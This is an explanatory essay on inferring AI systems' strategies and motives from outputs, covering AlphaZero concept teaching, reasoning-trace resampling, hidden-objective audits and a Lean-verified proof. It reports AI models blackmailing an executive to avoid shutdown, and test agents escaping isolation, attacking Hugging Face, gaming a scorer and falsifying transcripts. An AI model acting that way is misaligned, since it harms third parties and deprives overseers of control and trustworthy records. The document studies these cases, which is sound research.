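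The other experiment involved 45 people and three agents driving on a simulated motorway, each with a different reward. Participants said which agent in a pair showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the agent that kept its distance all happened to show it in the bottom lane, so it looked like the agent whose reward favoured that lane. Disagreement summaries did somewhat worse on one question in the other comparison, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task.

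Clips show what an agent does, but viewers have to guess why. Septon and colleagues (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS with *reward decomposition*, which splits each action value into the parts of the reward it comes from. If a driving agent values changing lanes at 8, the display might show that 6 comes from speed and 2 from safety. In their user studies, the breakdown helped people identify an agent's priorities more than the choice of clips did, though the choice of clips also helped when two agents' priorities were similar. The breakdown is only possible if the designers divided the reward into parts and trained the agent to estimate each one, so it isn't available for most systems that outsiders want to understand.

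Evidence from people is still limited. The experiments by Amir and Amir, Lage and colleagues, and Amitai and Amir had 354 participants in total, all recruited online to judge agents in simple simulations. Only Lage and colleagues asked participants to predict an agent's actions. None of the experiments tested whether a summary helps people anticipate rare failures, and the participants lacked expert knowledge that might have helped them interpret a few examples. A study of AlphaZero instead tested four of the best chess players in the world.

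### Finding chess ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero learned without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the network had developed many representations that correspond closely to human chess concepts.

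Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, a large lead at this level. For each position, AlphaZero's search provides a preferred continuation and others that it considered and rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference and that the network represents that concept as a direction in its internal activity.

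A *concept vector* v assigns a weight to every number in one layer of the network. For a position with activations z, the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The program searches for a vector that gives the preferred continuation a higher score than the rejected one at every step, and it favours vectors with few non-zero weights. For plans that avoid something, it can reverse the comparison. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and these were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. Both (0, 1, 0), which gives scores of 5 and 3, and (0, 0, −1), which gives scores of −1 and −4, would work. The layers the team searched have 16,384 numbers, which leaves far more room for this kind of ambiguity. To narrow the choice, the researchers added comparisons with continuations that AlphaZero rejected at later moves.

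Many of the vectors they found were useless, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the team collected more positions where it favoured AlphaZero's preferred line. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this version did better than another copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

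The second filter was for novelty. The team fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and checked which set of activations could better reconstruct each concept vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many components they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

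The word "novel" overstates what this filter measures. A concept passes if AlphaZero's network represents it better through AlphaZero's games than through a sample of human games, but a grandmaster might already know it. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, but argue that the way AlphaZero combines and applies them can still be new.

### Four grandmasters take the test

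The positions for each surviving concept became chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) names Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave as the four participants, but doesn't identify which results are whose.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any explanation in words or any indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

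| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16, so one of their figures is probably a misprint. Either way, the gain is one puzzle.

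One concept is to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's position and exploit it much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The detour does White no harm, and the pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and is better, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

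Another concept was to gain space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected the right pawn advance in a later one, because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero had evaluated the rook as badly placed there. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster didn't learn this concept.

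Across the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. The number of puzzles solved can only change by whole numbers, and any set of whole numbers with this average and this split between gains and losses has a standard error of at least about 0.3. Even at 0.3, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the paper implies.

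A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. They may have learned the specific concepts, or they may just have learned to look for strange, slow moves because those tended to be the answers. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players at this level are less prone to it, because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. The puzzles in the final round may also have been a little easier by chance, since the researchers assigned puzzles to rounds at random and each player solved only a few. The experiment with network students did include a control, in which some of them trained on random AlphaZero positions. The researchers could have made a similar comparison without finding more grandmasters by also testing each of them on a concept they hadn't studied. Equal improvement on that concept would have meant that the grandmasters had learned something general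 about the kind of moves AlphaZero plays.

The players may also have learned more than their scores show. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, but in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments before choosing another. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

The study's results suggest that a few examples can teach an expert something about a superhuman system if someone with full access chooses them. They don't show that experts can reconstruct AlphaZero's strategy from its games. The positions the grandmasters saw were chosen mainly using the network's internal activity, along with search records and earlier versions of the program. An outsider with only a database of AlphaZero's moves couldn't have made the same selection, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the program's code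 and games are proprietary.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. The researchers write that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without anyone producing an account of its strategy. Walter Browne may have done much the same when he studied for a week before beating Thompson's table. Such a skill is useful to a player, but other people can't check or correct it as they could a written account.

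### Copying a policy without explaining it

The student networks in the AlphaZero study were trained to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on positions chosen to teach a concept. After 50 passes through a small set of these positions, a student did as well on new puzzles for the concept as AlphaZero had done after a further 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. The students' success on new puzzles didn't make the concept any easier for a person to state.

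Ruoss and colleagues (2024) copied a chess program on a much larger scale in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used Stockfish to evaluate the possible moves in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. The network plays the move it predicts Stockfish would rate highest. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, though Stockfish is stronger.

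Most of the positions in those games were new to the network, so it can't have been looking up stored answers. It must have learned patterns in Stockfish's evaluations that are enough to predict many of Stockfish's choices. But those patterns are spread across the network's 270 million parameters, so anyone who wants to understand them has to explain a second opaque system.

A copy can still be useful to investigators because they can run it as often as they like and look inside it, even if they can't access the original. But their findings may not be true of the original. For example, Stockfish chooses its moves by searching through huge numbers of continuations, while the network that imitates it doesn't search.

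## Inferring a language model's reasoning from part of its text

Stockfish and the network that copies it produce moves without giving reasons. Many language models do write out reasons before answering, in a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought. But a trace is also an output, and the same model may write a quite different one if someone asks the same question again, so we can't assume that a trace explains how the model works.

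### One trace out of many

A language model samples each token from probabilities that depend on all the text before it, so one early word can change everything that follows. Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times and says yes 70 times. Someone who reads only one of those 70 traces can't tell that the model answers no about 30% of the time, or which sentence, if any, led it to answer yes instead.

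Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use *resampling* to find out. They cut a trace just before a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest again 100 times, and compare the outcomes with those of continuations that kept the sentence. The model sometimes starts again with the same idea in other words, so they count only continuations where the new sentence has a clearly different meaning. The importance of the sentence is then

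Σ p′(k) ln( p′(k) / p(k) )

where p(k) is the share of continuations with outcome k when the sentence is present, and p′(k) is the share without it. If removing a sentence cuts the rate of some behaviour from 60% to 20%, its importance is about 0.33. A sentence that makes no difference has an importance of 0.

The team applied this to a scenario by researchers at Anthropic. An AI assistant at a fictional company reads in company emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models: two from the Qwen series, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its role,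 such as planning, finding leverage or self-preservation.

At first, all the roles seemed about equally important. One problem was that a model often brings back a deleted idea. If the experimenter deletes a plan to threaten the executive, the model may come up with the same plan three sentences later, and the outcome stays the same. The researchers therefore had a program find the closest match to the deleted sentence in the new text. If the match was close enough, the program resampled from that point, and it repeated this until the idea no longer came back. They call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

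Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and the model made threats 60% of the time, that would be a change of two to four percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance with 100 continuations. Planning sentences mattered more. Adding self-preservation sentences to a trace also made almost no difference.

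A reader of one of these traces would probably conclude that the model resorted to blackmail to survive. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the sentence about survival caused the threat. It is weaker evidence about whether survival was the motive, because deleting the sentence leaves the emails about the shutdown in place, and the model can respond to those without writing about them. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. The finding also comes from a single scenario.

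Many earlier experiments tested reasoning traces by inserting new sentences into them. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences, which had the same kind of meaning but which the model itself had produced at that point in the trace, had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The models continued as though nothing had been inserted after about 25% of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

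Models can also detect an edit and correct it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open models in seven ways, including inserting false facts, random characters and the opening of an unrelated argument. They used only problems that all nine models had solved, and sampled eight continuations after each change. In most cases, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer, often after an expression of doubt such as "wait". Recovery could more than triple a trace's length.

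If an experimenter inserts an error into a model's reasoning trace and the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the trace carefully enough to catch the error. The trace matters only in the second case, and the experimenter can't tell from the answer alone which case occurred.

### Does the whole trace show the computation?

Even someone who had every possible continuation would have only text, and the model might settle on an answer internally before writing reasons for it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this by interrupting a model after every sentence and forcing it to answer immediately.

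The result is a sequence of answers, such as C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D. The researchers smooth out brief deviations like the single B and find the last change that persists, here from C to D. The text after that point didn't change the answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote 760 tokens on average after the last change. Both figures vary widely between tasks.

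| Task given to Qwen3-4B | Queries | Answer changed at least once | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 33% | 867 |
| Numerical answer | 500 | 77% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 1,000 | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1,000 | 1% | 856 |

The model's choice of tool was nearly always settled before it wrote anything, and changed in only 12 of 1,000 queries. But on numerical problems, the answer changed in about three quarters of cases, and in at least 85% for another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The figure of 760 tokens appears to be the plain average of the last column. If so, those 12 queries make up a quarter of that average's weight.

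The title also assumes that a model has decided once its answer stops changing, and that the rest is explanation. But the rest might be checking, as when a chess player spots a good move and spends ten minutes looking for a flaw before playing it. Datta and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-4B early could save about 500 tokens per query while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. Most of the omitted text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, but some of it corrected mistakes. On three harder sets of questions, models wrote between 32% and 67% of their tokens after their answer last changed. The researchers didn't study much larger models or much longer traces.

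Researchers have also built models that, instead of writing out their reasoning, feed their internal activity back in as the next step. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examines two such designs, each built on two small language models, that take six hidden steps before answering. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models could almost always give the same answers without any hidden steps. Comparable models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it to reach a stable answer.

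The hidden steps did matter for arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could find the expected calculation in the models' internal activity for 65% to 93% of correct predictions, depending on the model. The problems came with worked solutions, so they knew what to look for. When they searched without a solution, they could still find and verify a chain of reasoning for most correct predictions, but only for a minority of wrong ones. The search would therefore be less useful for explaining why a model fails, which is when an observer most needs it.

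### Influences that a trace leaves out

A reasoning trace can contribute to an answer and still omit something else that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

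They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the trace. If the hint had worked through a single bad step, the share would have jumped at that step. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it seems to have reconsidered less.

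Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back over a step. These small biases add up, so an inspector looking for one dishonest sentence may not find any. Macar and colleagues think such traces are better described as genuine but biased reasoning than as justifications for an answer the model already had, as other researchers have described them. One of their reasons is that hints of this kind fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. They deliberately picked questions where the hint worked and traces that left it out, so their results show how an unmentioned hint can act, but not how often this happens.

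In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job applicants. They used eight résumés and changed only the names, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Earlier research had found that such names can affect a model's decisions, though the traces almost never mention race or gender. They generated 500 traces for each résumé with each type of name, and grouped similar sentences together. They found, for example, that calling an applicant overqualified made the model more likely to say no.

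They then compared the names suggesting Black women with those suggesting white men. The kinds of sentence more common for the Black women tended to be more favourable to the applicant than those more common for the white men, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A reader with one trace might see a reasonable remark about overqualification, because the bias shows up only in how often the model makes that remark about different people.

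Omissions may be less of a worry when a problem is too complex for a model to solve without writing, because the model then has to put its goals and intermediate conclusions into the trace. Macar and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) for this argument and think it may apply to the blackmail scenario. If the argument holds, traces are better evidence of elaborate plans than of small biases, because a hint or a name can tip a close decision without being mentioned, while a plan to threaten someone by email takes several steps to work out.

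### When users see only an answer or a summary

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide their models' full reasoning traces, so most users see only the answer and perhaps a summary. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers 408. It may have added 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, subtracted 17 from 17 × 25, or remembered the result. All three give 408, so the answer doesn't favour any of them. A summary such as "I split the multiplication into easier parts", if accurate, makes memory less likely but still fits both calculations.

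When a model is asked for 17 × 24, a wrong answer can reveal more about its method than the correct answer, 408. An answer of 391 suggests that the model started from 17 × 25, which is 425, and subtracted 17 twice instead of once. An answer of 308 suggests that it added 340 and 68 and forgot to carry a 1. Someone who sees only correct answers has to choose the method that seems most natural to them, which may not be the one the model used.

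A summary leaves much of the reasoning to such guesses. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) conclude that the hidden reasoning is much more detailed than the summary. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) estimate that the traces of one OpenAI model are typically about 4.2 times as long as their summaries. They also found that reconstructed traces can be useful for training other models, whether or not the reconstructions match the originals.

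A reconstruction's usefulness for teaching is not evidence that it is accurate. A student can learn multiplication from a clear worked example even if the person who got the answer did it another way. A reconstructed trace may even teach better because it leaves out the dead ends, but someone studying how the original model works would want to see them.

### Finding a model's habits in many traces

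With enough full traces, an observer can study what a model tends to do rather than why it gave one answer. This first requires a list of habits to look for, which researchers usually write themselves, so they may miss habits they didn't expect. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model, Llama 3.3, propose the list.

Llama first reads two models' traces on the same question and describes how their habits differ. The models have code names such as "Omelet", so that Llama can't rely on prior information about them. It then marks which of the proposed habits appear in 40 more pairs of traces. A simple statistical classifier weights each habit by how well it predicts which model wrote a trace, then tries to match the traces in further pairs to their models. When it gets a pair wrong, Llama reads that pair with the correct labels and adds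 new habits to the list. The process ends when the list hasn't changed for 20 attempts in a row, or after a set number of traces. The researchers then test the classifier on questions they held back.

Seed-Coder, a model whose makers trained its reasoning on programming problems, wrote a Python function in about 20% of its reasoning traces on one set of maths problems. Qwen3-8B used code in only 2%, and only to interpret code that was already in the question. Given equal numbers of traces from both models, a trace containing code would be about 10 times as likely to come from Seed-Coder. But most traces contain no code, so a classifier that relied on this habit alone would be right only 59% of the time and would need to use many habits to do better.

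Chen and colleagues collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models on maths, science and programming questions. The classifier told two models apart with 80% to 100% accuracy when they differed substantially in size, origin or speciality, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate for models of similar size. Counting how often each habit occurred usually worked better than noting whether it occurred at all. The smaller Qwen3 models more often repeated their reasoning without making progress, and one of Microsoft's Phi models kept checking that its answer was in the required format.

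That last habit, repeatedly checking the format, may be an excellent way to recognise the Phi model, but it reveals little about how the model solves problems. The method also can't find habits that both models share equally, since it only looks for differences. Chen and colleagues point out that it may miss some differences too, because the search can stop once it has found enough to tell the models apart.

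To test whether the habits affect performance, the researchers had smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own traces, add or remove steps to match the habits that went with correct answers, and expand the edited summaries. This raised accuracy on difficult science questions by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models. The fourth did worse than with its original traces, but better than with summaries it had expanded without edits. The habits therefore have some influence on the answers, and this experiment is stronger evidence of that than classification alone.

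### Records too large to read

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate how the agents had behaved and reasoned. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

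The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and full reasoning. At two minutes each, the messages and files alone would take one person nearly 300 working days to read. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

OpenAI supplied the datasets, and after their first visit the investigators asked how it had chosen the records in them. After the second visit, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI produced a more comprehensive set for the third, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The analysis covered only agents that had used the message board at some point. Over 90% of the 533 agents active there at the height of the attack quickly joined in, but that figure may not apply to the many agents that never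 found the board.

To find patterns, the investigators had AI systems classify the messages. They merged attempts to trick the automated scorer directly with attempts to tamper with logs, because the classifier was especially bad at telling the two apart. For one question, they drew 30 agents at random and found that nine had taken on work from a single coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

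The hardest question was why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", although an obvious guess is that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

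The evidence for this motive is fairly good, despite the cautious wording. Agents that already have the answers gain little by stealing them, so the conclusion doesn't depend only on the reasons they wrote down, and the self-preservation sentences show that a stated reason may have little effect on what a model does. The explanation for why individual agents joined depends more on their traces. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not join.

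The agents had also tampered with some of the records. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had successfully falsified. The investigators found only small-scale falsification, though they may have missed some that was more skillful. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote about fooling the scorer, never about fooling people. The agents also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which makes it more trustworthy than the record of actions in this respect.

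OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from allowing such investigations affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. A commenter on the report's LessWrong copy objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have.

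In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators judged that they had "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. The investigator added that they had no strong reason to expect their AI assistants to sabotage the work. Future investigators may not be able to assume that. This investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so it couldn't trace the behaviour to its origins. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

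### An audit with a known answer

Nobody knows the agents' actual motives, so we can't check how accurately Wijk and colleagues inferred them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made such a check possible by giving a language model a known objective. They trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

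Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them, they used unusual prompts, searches of the training data and tools that pick out features in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed to identify the objective.

This fits the view that outputs alone are often not enough, but one failure is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would be a one in four chance that it would be the one without access. Access to the training data was also unusually valuable here, because the researchers had taught the model about the flaws by training it on documents that described them. A team that found those documents had most of the answer. If an objective emerged by accident during training,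 the data might contain no such description.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) built an open version of the model from Llama 3.3 so that people outside Anthropic can study it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the original model to AI investigators instead of human teams. An AI investigator that could not search the training data found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. An investigator without the training data is therefore likely, but not certain, to fail, and one AI investigator's failure to find an objective is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

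## Machine-made proofs too long to read

The audit teams couldn't be sure they had found the real objective until the researchers who planted it told them. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can verify whether a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was about 17.4 million lines of code. A day later, experts had excellent reason to believe it, but nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood why it worked.

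### What a proof checker establishes

In *formal verification*, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of a logical system. Alpöge and Claude used Lean for this, as OpenAI did for some of its October results. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person would only write the numbers as 2m and 2n and note that they add up to 2(m + n). In Lean, the proof also has to use the definition of "even" and the law that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). Both are in Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians maintain for general use.

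Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, checks proofs. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. The kernel itself could have a bug, so programmers have written other versions in different programming languages, and these versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

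Lean's kernel can accept a file that doesn't prove what its author claims. Someone could define the zeros of a function in a way that makes a hard theorem trivial, or add the theorem itself as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days before Alpöge's release. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

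A formal check can be stricter than an expert's reading. The start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all of them minor. Very long Lean proofs weren't new. In September 2026, a swarm of Anthropic's agents had taken 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in some 13 million lines. Mathematicians already had a written proof of that theorem, but they had none of the Riemann Hypothesis.

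### The proof, its ideas and the search

Someone who asks how a proof works may be asking about any of three things. The *proof* is the complete chain of steps. Its *ideas* are the few facts that let a person see why the steps fit together and rebuild most of them. The *search* is everything people or programs did to find the proof, including failed attempts.

In Nim with small heaps, a proof could list, for every position, either a winning move or a reply to each possible move. A computer could check such a list almost instantly. When the heap sizes are written in binary, a winning move leaves an even number of 1s in every column, and anyone who knows this rule doesn't need the list. Neither the list nor the rule shows how Bouton came to think of binary numbers.

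Lean checks only the proof, which is one output of the AI system. The system's strategy for doing mathematics lies in the search that produced that proof.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about how prime numbers are distributed. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of primes to the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He proposed that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have real part ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

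Alpöge's release had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no paper. It was about seven times as long as Mathlib, which had nearly 2.4 million lines when Asher and Pellegrino measured it in *Lean Census* (2026).

The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library, certify in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from 21 November, that the proof passes all four of Buzzard's tests. The checks took about a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked on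 an exported copy of the raw proof, so malicious code hidden in the files couldn't interfere.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own records of checking the proof. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, con-leche accepted the proof in about 3 minutes and another checker, nanoda, in about 28. A third checker reached its limit on calculation steps on five files, but passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. He also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge hadn't added the hypothesis as an assumption.

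There is little doubt that the proof is correct, because several independently written checkers would have to share the same fault for it to be wrong. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the result also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not the broader conjectures of this type. It adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

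### Reading a few lines at random

People couldn't have gained this confidence by sampling. At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read the whole proof. Suppose they read 10,000 random lines instead, and exactly one line in the proof is wrong. Even if they are sure to recognise the error when they see it, the chance that it is in their sample is

10,000 / 17,374,215 ≈ 0.06%

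If a proof of 17.4 million lines contained one wrong line, reviewers would have to read half the proof, or 8.7 million lines, for an even chance of finding it. If they checked a random sample of 10,000 lines and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 3 in 10,000, so the proof could still contain about 5,200 wrong lines. A Go program that blundered on so few of its moves would be very strong, but a single wrong step can invalidate a proof.

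Random checks are far more likely to expose a bogus proof if someone first rewrites the proof in a special code. The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which computer scientists proved in 1992, implies that any formal proof can be put into a form, longer but not hopelessly so, that a checker can test by reading a small number of bits at random places. That number doesn't grow with the length of the proof. A correct proof always passes. If the claim has no proof of the stated length, anything offered as one will fail each test at least half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent tests is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

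This works because the code spreads every error widely. Suppose the original text is just the three bits 101. There are eight ways to choose a set of its positions, including none and all of them. The encoded list has one entry for each set, which records whether the bits at those positions include an odd or even number of 1s. If someone changes the last bit of the original, the entry changes for the four sets that include the last position. In longer texts too, one changed bit always alters half the list. A checker who looks up one random entry therefore has an even chance of noticing a one-bit change to the original.

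The checker also has to confirm that the list is of this kind. It can pick two random sets of positions, A and B, and look up the entries for A, for B, and for the positions that are in exactly one of them. The third entry should be odd if exactly one of the first two is odd, and even otherwise. Similar random tests can establish that the encoded text is a valid proof. This code is far too long for practical use, since a text of only 20 bits needs a list of over a million entries. Proofs of the PCP theorem use much shorter codes that spread errors in a similar way.

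A checker who has read a few hundred bits of such a code can be nearly certain that a proof exists without having any idea how the proof works, because each bit mixes material from many parts of the proof and means nothing by itself. Producing the code also requires having the whole proof. Ten thousand lines of ordinary Lean, by contrast, reveal something about the proof's subject and style but almost nothing about whether it is correct.

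A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote that Lean had made the PCP theorem obsolete, at least for proofs. That seems right in this case, because the theorem helps when reading the whole proof is impractical, and con-leche read all of Alpöge's in three minutes. Neither method explains why the hypothesis is true.

### Maps of an unread proof

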